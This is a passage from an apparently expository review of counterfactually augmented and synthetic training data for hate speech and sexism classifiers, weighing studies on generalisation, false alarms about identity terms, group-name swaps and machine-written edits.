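Their argument uses a simple linear model. Suppose that a feature has an association of strength m with the label in the original data. If the editor changes other words and leaves this feature alone, it has the same value in the edited text but the label is now the opposite, so the association there is −m. If originals and edits are equally common, the overall association is

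½ × m + ½ × (−m) = 0

This holds for every unedited feature. If the editor always changes the target, "lazy" looks as spurious as "football". Ideally, editors change all the core features, and the model learns to use those and ignore the rest. If they change only some, the model also learns to ignore the core features they left unedited, which are real evidence. Joshi and He prove that the model can then do worse than one trained without edits, if the edited features carry too small a share of the evidence.

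One study tested this with RoBERTa on inference problems and on yes-or-no questions about a passage. It sorted existing edits into types, such as replacing single words, inserting words or changing a negation, then trained the model on one type at a time and tested it on every type.

The inference results support the theory. A model trained on insertions classified 79% of other insertions correctly, compared with 75% for a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples. On changed negations, the insertion-trained model scored only 55%, compared with 69% for the model trained on ordinary examples. CAD beat ordinary data in only four of the 15 combinations where the training and test edits differed in type.

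On the yes-or-no questions, however, CAD beat ordinary data in 10 of the 12 such combinations. Training on word replacements, for example, raised accuracy on changed quantities from 61% to 71%. This doesn't fit the claim that edits of one type crowd out other evidence. A likely reason is that edits made up about 7% of the yes-or-no training questions, compared with half of the inference examples, so the model could still learn what the edits didn't cover from the ordinary questions.

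As the theory predicts, accuracy on a different inference dataset rose when Joshi and He included more types of edit in the inference training set while keeping it at 1,400 examples. On that dataset, training on CAD worked better than training on ordinary data below about 2,000 examples, but worse with more. They suggest that this is because workers keep making the same kinds of edit, while new ordinary texts continue to provide new evidence.

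Other results raise doubts about CAD for stronger models. On the outside inference dataset, BERT scored 60.2% with CAD and 59.7% without, while RoBERTa, which had learned from much more text, scored 70.0% with CAD and 73.8% without. Workers had often added negations to make one sentence contradict another, so models trained on CAD relied more on words such as "not". On examples where that cue was misleading, accuracy fell from 63% to 56%. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) had already found that, for inference, CAD did no better than the same amount of ordinary data and could make models less robust on difficult examples.

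None of these experiments concerns harmful language, and the equal-sized comparisons on hate speech and sexism did favour CAD. The difference may lie in the tasks. Inference depends on how two sentences relate, which can change in many ways, and any set of edits will miss most of them. An attack on a group mainly combines hostility with a target group, and editors can change either. But the warning about unedited features still applies. If nearly four in five sexism edits change a gender word, a classifier learns little from them about the rest of the sentence. The doubts about stronger models also matter, since the tests on hate speech and sexism used nothing larger than BERT.

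Keeping edits minimal may limit their variety. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model make looser edits to film reviews, and in some settings these were better training data than edits written by people.

### Pairing every target with every insult

Researchers can also plan the variety in their training data. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) worked with PLEAD, a dataset that marks the words that name a target, make a threat or compare people to animals or objects. They used language models to generate about 364,000 artificial posts in which every target appeared equally often with every hostile expression. In such data, the phrase "are terrorists" does not predict which group a post mentions. The posts break the same kind of association that minimal edits do, although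 they are not minimal edits themselves.

Their first experiment shows that even a model much larger than BERT learns phrases together with their surroundings. They trained Gemma, a 9-billion-parameter model, to mark threats in PLEAD. Its F1 was 74% on other PLEAD posts but 57% on the artificial ones, although it had seen all the threatening phrases in training. For instance, it recognised "should be shot" in a direct insult but missed it in a sentence about what some people believe. A model trained on artificial posts scored 76% on similar posts and 73% on PLEAD.

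The effect on whole posts was smaller. The researchers wrote eight tests containing unfamiliar targets, expressions or combinations and replaced three quarters of the original training data with artificial posts. Micro F1, which is similar to accuracy here, rose from 46–47% to 49–50% for both Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B. The gain was consistent, but an expert who checked a sample of the test posts found only 76% of their labels correct.

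The same replacement also lowered performance on PLEAD itself, by 12% for ordinary classifiers and by less than 2% for models that first marked the targets and threats and then derived the verdict by fixed rules. The rule-based models lost nearly 30% when the researchers removed all the real posts, because the artificial ones don't reflect what people usually write. They also did worse on posts that quoted hate to object to it, because they had become better at spotting hostile phrases and a fixed rule could then wrongly label the post as hateful.

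### Changing the style and keeping the label

CAD depends on editors to separate the features that determine the label from those that don't. Some causal training methods are meant to build that separation into the model instead. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (Zhao, Patwa and colleagues, 2026) presents one called CADET, which assumes that a post reflects the writer's motivation, the target, the style and the wider context, including the platform. Style means whether hate is explicit, with slurs and open insults, or implicit, with sarcasm and insinuation.

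CADET first uses RoBERTa to turn a post into numbers, then extracts a separate representation of each of the four factors. During training, it penalises overlap between the factors and any traces of the context in the other three. The classifier sees only the motivation. CADET also creates counterfactuals inside the model, without generating any text. It flips the style from explicit to implicit or the reverse, leaves the other factors alone, and adds a penalty if the verdict changes:

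penalty = (verdict before the flip − verdict after the flip)²

Unlike the edits in CAD, these counterfactuals keep the label, so they teach the model to ignore a change.

In the published equations, the classifier uses only the motivation, which doesn't change when the style is flipped, so this penalty would always be zero. The software presumably calculates it differently, because removing the penalty reduced F1 from 0.99 to 0.75 in one test.

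Zhao and colleagues trained models on explicit hate and tested them on implicit hate, then did the reverse. The table compares CADET's F1 with the best F1 among ten other models, two of which were earlier causal methods.

| Dataset | Explicit to implicit: CADET | Best other model | Implicit to explicit: CADET | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
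| AbuseEval | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Four-round English dataset | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

CADET scored highest every time, usually by 1 to 8 points. The one very large gain, on AbuseEval, is doubtful because the paper's text gives the score as 0.90 instead of 0.99. Comparisons between models are also uncertain because the paper describes all the scores as macro F1, but some can only be F1 for the hateful class. For example, BERT's score of 0.25 on AbuseEval follows from a precision of 0.14 and a recall of 1.00, which means it flagged nearly everything.

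In another test, GPT-4 reworded 1,000 explicitly hateful tweets as implicit hate, and people selected 375 that kept the original meaning and target. CADET, trained only on explicit hate, scored 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the next best model and 0.56 for HateBERT. This isolates the change in style better than comparing different posts does. But the researchers left their harmless rewordings out of the scores, so the test measures how much hate each model caught but not how often it raised false alarms.

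The experiments didn't include a model trained on CAD, so they can't show which approach generalises better. They also test only changes of style, and datasets differ in other ways too. Ignoring style suits hate speech detection but not toxicity detection, because rudeness is part of what counts as toxicity.

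## When does counterfactual training cause more false alarms about identity terms?

When an editor makes a sexist post harmless by replacing "women", a classifier trained on both versions learns little from the words they share and relies heavily on "women". It may find more sexism, but it may also flag harmless posts about women. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) looked for such false alarms in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, using the same kinds of model and mostly the same data as in their 2021 study.

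They trained BERT and logistic regression models with and without CAD, then tested them on posts from the outside datasets that contained a gender word (for sexism) or an identity term or slur (for hate speech). The resulting test sets had 2,224 posts for sexism (53% sexist) and 1,490 tweets for hate speech (42% hateful).

### Fewer misses, more false alarms

The table shows each model's results without CAD, then with it.

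| Task and model | False positive rate | False negative rate | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, BERT | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.44 → 0.24 | 0.60 → 0.65 |
| Sexism, BERT | 0.16 → 0.37 | 0.64 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.65 |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | 0.12 → 0.31 | 0.93 → 0.53 | 0.40 → 0.58 |
| Sexism, logistic regression | 0.19 → 0.29 | 0.71 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.56 |

Training with CAD made every model miss less abuse but flag more harmless posts. Macro F1 rose in every row, so a developer who looked only at that score would see the improvement but not the extra false alarms.

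Judging from BERT's error rates for sexism, training on CAD let it catch about 365 more sexist posts but also made it flag about 220 more harmless ones. That may be acceptable when half the posts are sexist. But if only 1% of 10,000 posts with gender words were sexist and the error rates stayed the same, the CAD model would catch 31 more sexist posts and flag 2,079 more harmless ones. Sen and colleagues are particularly worried about people who mention their identity when they report or protest against abuse.

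The third row's baseline model is unusually bad. Without CAD, it flagged harmless tweets more often than hateful ones (12% versus 7%). This fits the earlier finding that its strongest cue for hate was the word "love".

### Could a lower threshold do the same?

Lowering a classifier's threshold also catches more abuse but causes more false alarms, and it requires no edited texts. Sen and colleagues report error rates at only one threshold, but those rates allow a rough comparison.

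Take the BERT sexism model trained without CAD, which catches 36% of sexist posts and flags 16% of harmless ones. Suppose we also flag a random quarter of the posts it lets through. Its false positive rate rises to the same level as with CAD:

0.16 + 0.25 × 0.84 = 0.37

The share of sexist posts it catches rises too:

0.36 + 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.52

Lowering the threshold should work better than random flagging, because it adds the posts with the next-highest scores. If the scores of sexist and harmless posts formed two bell curves of equal width, the model with the lower threshold would catch about 62% of the sexist posts. The CAD model caught 67%, so a lower threshold could account for most of its apparent gain.

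For hate speech, the same calculation gives 61% with random flagging and 63% with a lower threshold, compared with 76% for the CAD model. Here the edits do seem to have made BERT better at distinguishing hateful tweets from harmless ones that mention the same groups.

The bell curves are only an assumption. A proper comparison would use subgroup AUC, which *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines as AUC calculated only on texts that mention a particular group. It stays the same if training raises the scores of those texts without changing their order. Two companion measures compare the group's texts with all other texts. One falls when harmless texts about the group score too high, and the other falls when harmful texts about it score too low.

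Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, used a different training method, giving more weight to examples from rarer groups when training DistilBERT on news comments. For comments that mention white people, the measure of false alarms improved from 0.78 to 0.88, but the measure of missed toxicity worsened from 0.95 to 0.83. Subgroup AUC did not change. Together, these measures show that the new weights exchanged one kind of error for the other without making the model better at judging comments about the same group.

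Surana also tried choosing a separate threshold for each group. The ordinary model's error rate was 19.9 percentage points higher on comments mentioning white people than on comments mentioning no group, and the new threshold reduced this gap only to 19.7 points. A threshold can't do much if the model ranks a group's comments badly.

### The exception on HateCheck

Sen and colleagues also tested their models on HateCheck, using the whole suite for hate speech and 509 cases with gender words for sexism. For sexism, training BERT with CAD raised its false positive rate from 0.32 to 0.49 and lowered its false negative rate from 0.57 to 0.41. The CAD model thus caught 59% of the sexist cases, hardly more than the 57% that the model trained without CAD would have caught if it had flagged enough extra cases at random to reach the same false positive rate.

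The BERT model for hate speech was the exception. Its false positive rate fell from 0.24 to 0.08 and its false negative rate from 0.35 to 0.13. A different threshold can't explain both drops, because moving a threshold lowers one error rate only by raising the other.

To find out why, Sen and colleagues read cases that only the CAD model classified correctly. These included praise for minorities, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". More than half of the hate speech edits changed a word with a positive or negative meaning, and they suggest that this taught BERT to recognise friendly statements. BERT may also have learned from the unedited entries to associate "love" with hate, as logistic regression did. If so, the edits would have corrected a problem peculiar to this dataset.

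The edits also resemble HateCheck's harmless cases. Vidgen and colleagues, who created the training data, list four common ways in which their annotators edited texts:

- They changed the target, for example from "black people" to "the local council".
- They changed the sentiment, as in "It's wonderful having gay people round here".
- They negated an attack, as in "Muslims are not a threat to the UK".
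- They quoted hate or commented on it.

HateCheck has harmless tests for each of these, and two researchers, Bertie Vidgen and Zeerak Waseem, worked on both projects. The model trained with CAD was therefore trained on more of the kinds of text that HateCheck contains than the other model was. The result is good evidence that BERT can learn to recognise praise and negation from edited examples. It is weaker evidence about ordinary posts, since the same training raised the false positive rate on the outside tweets.

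### Edits that change the group

Sen and colleagues then trained models on data in which 20% of the examples were construct-driven edits, construct-agnostic edits, or an equal mixture of the two. For hate speech, construct-driven edits led to the highest false positive rate on both the outside tweets and HateCheck. For sexism, they also led to the highest rate on HateCheck, but the three types of training data had no clear order on the outside posts. On the hate speech cases in HateCheck, the mixture reduced false alarms without lowering macro F1.

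The researchers give exact rates only for in-domain posts. These are the results for sexism, on 886 posts with gender words:

| Edits in training data | BERT: harmless posts flagged | BERT: sexist posts missed | Logistic regression: harmless posts flagged | Logistic regression: sexist posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% | 24% | 26% |
| Construct-driven | 29% | 14% | 35% | 28% |
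| Construct-agnostic | 27% | 13% | 23% | 28% |
| Mixture | 25% | 16% | 25% | 27% |

BERT flagged more harmless posts after training on any kind of edit, with only small differences between the kinds. Training on construct-driven edits made logistic regression raise more false alarms and also miss more harmful posts.

For example, suppose 80% of sexist training texts and 50% of harmless ones contain a gender word. The word is then 0.80 / 0.50 = 1.6 times as common in sexist texts. Now suppose half of the harmless texts are replaced with copies of sexist texts that were edited to be harmless. If only 20% of these copies contain a gender word, because the editors usually removed it, the share among all harmless texts falls to 35%. The word is now 0.80 / 0.35 = about 2.3 times as common in sexist texts, which makes it stronger evidence of sexism than before.

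The sexism data are especially likely to cause these false alarms because most of the edits changed a gender word and all of them turned sexist texts into harmless ones. Edits that keep the word "women" but change what the text says about women would reduce the imbalance.

### Swapping groups without changing the label

Some researchers use the word "counterfactual" for a different kind of edit, which replaces one group's name with another's and keeps the label. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, ask how a classifier's score would change if a comment mentioned a different group. A classifier f is counterfactually fair if, for every text x and every swapped version x′,

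|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest difference one is willing to accept. Their ordinary toxicity classifier was far from meeting this condition. It gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02.

The researchers compared three remedies, using neural networks trained on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. "Blindness" replaces every listed identity term with the same marker, so the model knows that a comment mentions a group but not which one. Augmentation adds swapped copies of the training comments with their original labels. Logit pairing penalises the model when its scores for a comment and a swapped copy differ:

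total loss = classification error + λ × average |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here g is the model's total evidence before it converts this into a probability, and a larger λ means a heavier penalty. The table shows how toxic each model rated the same short sentence, "Some people are ...", when it ended with the name of one of four groups:

| Model | "Jewish" | "Muslim" | "straight" | "gay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
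| Ordinary | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Augmentation | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| Logit pairing (λ = 5) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Blindness makes the scores equal, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model wrongly flags all four sentences instead of one. Treating groups equally therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy. Logit pairing did better here because it made the scores both equal and low.

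Every model had an AUC of about 0.96 on Wikipedia comments. But on comments from another forum that mentioned the listed groups, the methods that reduced differences between groups flagged fewer harmless comments and missed more toxic ones. CAD did the opposite in most of Sen and colleagues' tests. A classifier learns to rely more on a group's name when the name is replaced and the label changes, and less when the name is replaced and the label stays the same.

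The benefit was mostly limited to the terms used in training. For those terms, logit pairing reduced the average difference on harmless comments from 0.140 to 0.002. For terms left out of training, it fell only from 0.091 to 0.076.

### When a swap changes the meaning

"That's so gay" uses "gay" as an insult, but "That's so straight" isn't a common insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric, because a classifier shouldn't have to treat both alike. They found 83 toxic comments that the ordinary model classified correctly and the model with logit pairing missed. One of the researchers judged that swapping the identity term in 27 of these produced an asymmetric pair.

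The definition of hate also affects whether swapping one identity term for another changes a text's label. Under the rules Vidgen and colleagues used, attacks on men, white people and heterosexuals don't count as hate, so replacing "women" with "men" in a hateful text changes its label to not hateful.

Garg and colleagues expected fewer asymmetric pairs among harmless comments, so they tried applying the penalty only to those comments. But the penalty still affected toxic comments, where the average difference between swapped versions fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The model had learned nearly the same internal representation for all the listed groups and used it in toxic comments as well.

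In *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) instead kept a swapped version of a sentence only if it was at least as probable as the original according to the language model GPT-2. For example, in a sentence telling Mexicans to go back to their countries, "Hispanics" is a plausible replacement but "women" is not.

With these swaps, BERT's F1 on Gab posts was 73.3, the same as without any. Using all swaps of non-hateful posts, as Garg and colleagues had proposed, reduced it to 70.0. On Stormfront posts, the filtered swaps raised F1 from 78.5 to 82.0. False positive rates on news sentences also varied less between groups. But the filter does not reliably identify which swaps preserve meaning. When the researchers themselves chose the better of two swaps, they agreed with GPT-2 only 63% of the time, where guessing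 would give 50%.

Swapping group names can also show whether a difference between groups comes from the name or from the surrounding words. GLM-5.3-Flash, one of the models that Wang and Song tested on HateCheck, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless cases about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the researchers compared only sentences identical apart from the group, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points. Much of the gap came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

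### Swaps in Dutch

Word-for-word swaps are harder in a language where adjectives change their endings. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, took 2,649 Dutch posts that mentioned a social group and made swapped copies in four ways. One method used a dictionary of similar terms, and another used the GPT-2 filter. The other two used a large language model, one with a fixed list of groups and one with a free choice of group.

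The dictionary turned "speak Dutch" into "speak Latina", and the GPT-2 filter let through grammatical errors. The large language model generally wrote better Dutch. But with the fixed list, it also replaced "black" with "white" in an idiom that literally means "to make someone black" and is used to mean "to discredit someone".

Bauer and colleagues then trained BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, on each set of copies. They tested it on short templates, some harmless ("hug" plus a group) and some toxic ("destroy" plus a group). The table shows how much the model's predictions differed between groups, where 0 means no difference.

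| Swaps used in training | Harmless templates | Toxic templates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Dictionary | 0.003 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| GPT-2 filter | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Language model, fixed list | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Language model, free choice | 0.011 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

Bauer and colleagues conclude that the swaps written by the large language model did not improve fairness, particularly for toxic texts. Their results support this only for the toxic templates, where all four methods increased the differences. On average, the machine-written swaps reduced the differences about as much as the dictionary swaps did, and they were better at equalising how often the classifier flagged each group.

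The researchers suspect that unrealistic swaps caused the problem with toxic templates. Another possible cause is that the retrained models flagged less. Among ordinary posts, they correctly classified about 80% of the offensive ones, down from 91%, and between 81% and 84% of the acceptable ones, up from 72%. A model that flags less will treat groups alike on harmless templates, but it may start to miss toxic templates for only some groups.

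The experiment can't show how much the swaps themselves contributed, because no model received the same amount of extra training on unswapped posts. It also doesn't compare the four methods fairly. The GPT-2 filter led to the most equal treatment despite the bad grammar in its examples, but it also produced 49,104 training examples, more than twice as many as any other method.

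## Can language models write the counterfactual examples?

Language models can turn sexist posts into harmless ones fairly reliably. They fail much more often on hate speech, and training classifiers on their edits has usually helped less than training on edits by people. The models' main advantage is cost. Kaushik and colleagues' workers needed five minutes to edit a film review, and at that rate 12,000 edits would take 1,000 hours. For *People Make Better Edits* (2023), Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues paid $162 in total to have ChatGPT write about 40,000 edits and label about 100,000 test posts.

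### People, Polyjuice, Flan-T5 and ChatGPT

Sen and colleagues compared existing human edits with edits from three language models. Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2, makes general changes, such as adding a negation, that may or may not change the label. Flan-T5 and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, follow written instructions. The published instructions were to remove as much hate as possible with as few changes as possible.

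The researchers fine-tuned a separate RoBERTa model for each source of edits, using the same amount of data each time. They also trained one on a random mixture of human and machine edits. As in the 2021 study of CAD, edits made up half of the training data for hate speech and a quarter for sexism. Besides HateCheck, the researchers used four outside test sets for hate speech and three for sexism, while the earlier study used one for each.

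Human edits gave the best results on outside data for hate speech, and the mixture did best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits did nearly as well, while those from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 did poorly. For hate speech, the advantage of human edits over ChatGPT's was statistically significant in all five training runs, but with more than 60,000 test posts, even a small difference would be statistically significant.

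When asked to label the test posts itself, ChatGPT often did better than any of the trained models. However, it did badly on a sexism dataset published after its launch, so it may have seen the older datasets in training.

### How a failed edit becomes a wrong label

Sen and colleagues gave every machine edit the opposite label to its original without checking it, because automation was meant to save manual work. Two of them then labelled 100 edits from each program for each task, without looking at the originals. They found that 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits had not changed the label. For ChatGPT alone, the figures were 14% and 42%. Each program supplied the same number of edits, so the combined figures for Polyjuice and Flan-T5 must have been about 79% for sexism and 84% for hate speech.

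For example, Flan-T5 changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to say that men are less willing. The new sentence is still a stereotype, but it entered the training data labeled as non-sexist.

A wrongly labelled counterfactual can mislead the word-weight model from the earlier invented example. Suppose a program changes "immigrants are lazy" to "immigrants are idle" and labels the second sentence harmless. After one training step, "lazy" has a weight of +0.5, "idle" has −0.5 and "immigrants" has 0. The model now treats "idle", a synonym for the insult "lazy", as a sign of harmless text, so it gives "immigrants are idle" a probability of only 0.38 of being hateful.

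If the checked edits were typical, about a fifth of all labels were wrong in the hate speech training data that included ChatGPT's edits, compared with under 4% in the equivalent sexism data. This may explain why ChatGPT's edits fell further behind human ones on hate speech. But wrong labels don't explain everything, because the sexism mixture still did best even though, by the same estimate, roughly four in ten of its edits were mislabeled. The variety of its edits may have made up for some of the errors.

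### The size of the edits

The table shows how many words each source changed on average and how similar in meaning the edited texts were to the originals, where 1 means identical.

| Source | Words changed, sexism | Words changed, hate speech | Similarity, sexism | Similarity, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.42 | 6.68 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Polyjuice | 1.71 | 1.67 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
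| ChatGPT | 11.64 | 14.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Sen and colleagues conclude that the programs change either too little or too much. That fits the hate speech figures, but for sexism, people changed slightly fewer words than Flan-T5 did and chose the right ones to change.

The size of a model's edits also depends on the prompt. In *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-3.5 to identify the words that determine the label, replace them and leave everything else alone. The prompt also included a similar pair written by people. Relative to text length, the resulting hate speech edits were about half as large as human ones. A classifier gave the intended label to 54% of them, close to the 58% success rate in the manual check of ChatGPT's edits, so asking for smaller edits doesn't seem to solve the problem of failed ones.

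### What pointwise V-information adds

Overall scores don't show which edits are useful, so Sen and colleagues also scored each training example by its pointwise V-information, or PVI. This measures how much a text helps a particular kind of model to predict the label assigned to it:

PVI = log₂ [P(assigned label, given the text) / P(assigned label, without the text)]

Suppose a model gives each label a probability of 0.5 without the text. If adding the text raises the probability of the assigned label to 0.95, the PVI is log₂(0.95 / 0.5) = 0.93. If it lowers the probability to 0.13, the PVI is −1.94. A negative score means the text makes the other label more likely, often because the assigned one is wrong. The edit about men taking fewer risks scored −1.91.

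Edits from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 had the lowest scores, so the researchers suspected that the labels were wrong before they checked them by hand. Anyone using machine edits could save work by checking the lowest-scoring ones first.

When the training data included the mixture of edits, average PVI on the outside test sets rose from −0.05 to 0.10 for sexism and from −0.19 to 0.17 for hate speech. A negative average means that the model's confident mistakes outweighed what it had learned from the texts.

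ChatGPT's hate speech edits were slightly easier to learn than human ones, and the researchers suggest that the model learned little from them because they were so easy. The published examples support this. The five hate speech edits with the highest PVI all came from ChatGPT and contained the word "filthy". One called the coronavirus a filthy disease and was labelled as hate, although a disease is not a protected group. The model had apparently learned to associate hate with a word ChatGPT used often, so a high PVI doesn't prove that a label is right.

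### Refusals to write hateful text

Counterfactual examples for hate speech require edits that make hateful texts harmless and harmless texts hateful, but many language models refuse to do the second. Sen and colleagues removed replies containing the phrase "As a language model", but this missed ChatGPT refusals that were worded differently. Four of the five lowest-scoring hate speech edits were refusals left in the data with the label "hate", including one that called for kindness, respect and empathy. Training on such examples teaches a classifier to label appeals for tolerance as hateful.

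Filtering out every refusal would leave mostly edits that turn hateful text into harmless text. Like the one-sided sexism edits, these could cause false alarms about identity terms.

Llama 2 refused to produce any hate speech edits for Nguyen and colleagues. Newer models may refuse even more often, since Becker and colleagues found that GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS wrote nothing hateful when asked. *ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) points out that safety-trained models that do comply tend to give sanitised or generic answers. It therefore uses a language model only to write neutral texts. Small generators are first trained on real toxic posts, then learn to produce realistic text that is unlike the neutral examples. This avoids refusals but produces new toxic texts instead of minimal edits.

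A developer could also have a language model write the edits that make hateful text harmless and ask people to write the edits that make harmless text hateful. The two classes would then have different writers, so each would need some human edits to stop the classifier from relying on style.

### Later models

ChatGPT and Flan-T5 date from 2022 and 2023. Nguyen and colleagues also tested GPT-4 and two Mistral models on texts from the four-round English dataset. The second column shows how often a classifier gave the edited text the intended label. The other columns show the accuracy of a separate classifier trained on the original texts plus each set of edits.

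| Edits added | Intended verdict | Accuracy on unedited texts | Accuracy on human edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.3% | 83.3% |
| People | 87.4% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.1% | 70.3% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4 | 76.5% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 67.4% | 69.9% | 84.3% |
| Mistral, 56 billion parameters | 70.3% | 68.6% | 82.9% |

GPT-4's edits changed the classifier's verdict much more often than GPT-3.5's, but they were also three times as large. The classifier makes mistakes, so even perfect edits might not score 100%.

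None of the machine edits improved accuracy by more than 3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. The 24-point gain from human edits on unedited texts is surprising because human edits lowered in-domain scores in the 2021 study. The gain may come partly from how the researchers split the dataset, for instance if some test texts closely resembled human edits in the training set.

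Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SALAD*, got better results for sexism with edits from GPT-4o-mini. Their method trains RoBERTa on groups of three texts: an original x, a copy x⁺ with some unimportant words masked, and an edited version x⁻ with the opposite label. Besides the ordinary classification error, the model pays a penalty:

penalty = max(0, distance(x, x⁺) − distance(x, x⁻) + margin)

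The penalty moves the model's internal representations of the original and the masked copy closer together, and moves the representation of the edited version further from the original. If an edit has failed, the method separates two texts that should have the same label.

On one outside dataset, this method was 83.4% accurate, compared with 83.1% for ordinary training with human edits and 81.0% without edits. On human-edited texts, it was 88.5% accurate, compared with 91.8% for ordinary training with human edits and 49.2% without edits. Only the machine edits were used with the extra penalty, so the near tie on the outside dataset may not mean that the edits themselves are as good as human ones. Bae and colleagues tested machine edits without the penalty on other tasks, and the machine edits did slightly better than human ones on outside reviews and tweets (89.6% versus 88.9%) but worse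 on outside inference problems (68.8% versus 71.6%). They didn't have people or another model check the labels.

Language models can edit pictures as well. In *Labels or Input?*, Singh, Jaidka and Mukerjee (2025) made harmless versions of 2,479 hateful memes in which the hate was in the caption rather than the picture. One model described the picture, GPT-4o-mini wrote a neutral caption, and Gemini 2.0 Flash drew a new meme from the description and the caption. The researchers made no hateful versions because they didn't want to add to the hateful material online.

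Adding these memes to the training data raised F1 from 69.6 to 71.3 for the best model, and from 55.5 to 58.0 for a BERT model given only the captions. These gains are modest and could come partly from having about 1,500 more training examples, since there was no comparison with adding the same number of ordinary memes. Singh and colleagues had people check 200 pairs, and seven of the new memes had no caption. In another pair, the person in the original had a disability but the one in the new version did not. If that happened often, the training data would show disabled people mainly in hateful memes, and a classifier could learn to flag pictures of them.

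It is still unclear how reliably the models of late 2026 can edit a text to change its hate speech label. Researchers have often tested newer editing methods on other subjects. *iFlip* (2026), for example, uses film reviews, news articles and inference problems. Current models distinguish hateful from harmless HateCheck cases far better than GPT-3.5-era classifiers did, so they should be better at detecting a failed edit, but this won't help if they refuse to write the hateful half of the pairs.

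### Writing new texts instead of editing old ones

In much of the recent work on synthetic training data, the model writes new texts, as with ToxiGen, rather than making counterfactual edits to existing ones, so there is no original for comparison.

*PersonaHate* gave eight models descriptions of 2,285 imagined speakers and asked for each speaker's positive and negative views of 34 groups. The share of prompts that produced a usable answer ranged from 12% for Claude 3 Haiku to 99% for Llama 3.1 8B. An answer was labelled hateful if at least four of six automatic judges agreed. Half the prompts asked for negative views, but only 14% of the 791,283 answers were labelled hateful, so many labels would have been wrong if they had been taken from the prompts, as they were in ToxiGen.

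The roughly 67,000 texts selected for training include equal numbers of hateful and harmless ones for each group. As a result, a group's name alone doesn't help a classifier predict the label in the training data. Unlike minimal edits, though, this selection doesn't balance the other words.

Training on these texts raised the average F1 of Llama 3.1 8B on four outside datasets from 70.7 to 78.4. A RoBERTa model already trained on the four-round dataset gained 2 points. The tests left out posts labelled as merely offensive, which are among the hardest to distinguish from hate speech. Variety helped here too, as using eight generators instead of one added 3.9 points with the number of examples fixed at 10,000.

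New texts are also useful for subjects that no existing dataset covers, where an editor would first need to find suitable posts. After training on 540 generated examples about topics such as vaccines and the war in Ukraine, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 61.0 to 76.7 on real posts about those topics.

### Who should check the labels?

A second model can filter out failed edits. *DISCO* (2022) filtered GPT-3's edits of inference problems this way, and people found that the filtered edits changed the label correctly more often than human-written ones did, though the result depends on how the edits are checked.

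Nguyen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 human-edited texts, each with a right or wrong label, and asked whether the label was correct. Both models did well on film reviews, but on inference problems even GPT-4 accepted about 40% of the wrong labels. The models did better when they chose a label themselves, so a checker shouldn't see the intended label. GPT-4 also preferred its own edits, perhaps because they contained nothing harmful. A checker that prefers harmless text could approve edits that were meant to be hateful but weren't.

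Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, had 90 people judge edits by five Qwen and Llama models to news, film-review and inference examples. Participants judged that 42% to 73% of the film-review edits had changed the label, depending on the model and method. For one method, Llama 3 70B classified about 86% of its own edits as successful, while participants judged 42% of a sample of 45 successful. Judge models generally agreed best with participants when they were unrelated to the model that made the edits and had not been fine-tuned on the dataset. Even the best judge models differed from participants by 23 percentage points on average, and the researchers concluded that full automation was inadequate.

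Newer models are more accurate, but they can still misclassify one kind of review more often than another. The four that Wang and Song tested in 2026 correctly classified 78% to 90% of film reviews that people had edited to be positive, and 94% to 98% of the other reviews. A developer who discarded every edit that such a model labeled differently from the editor would lose more good positive edits than good negative ones.

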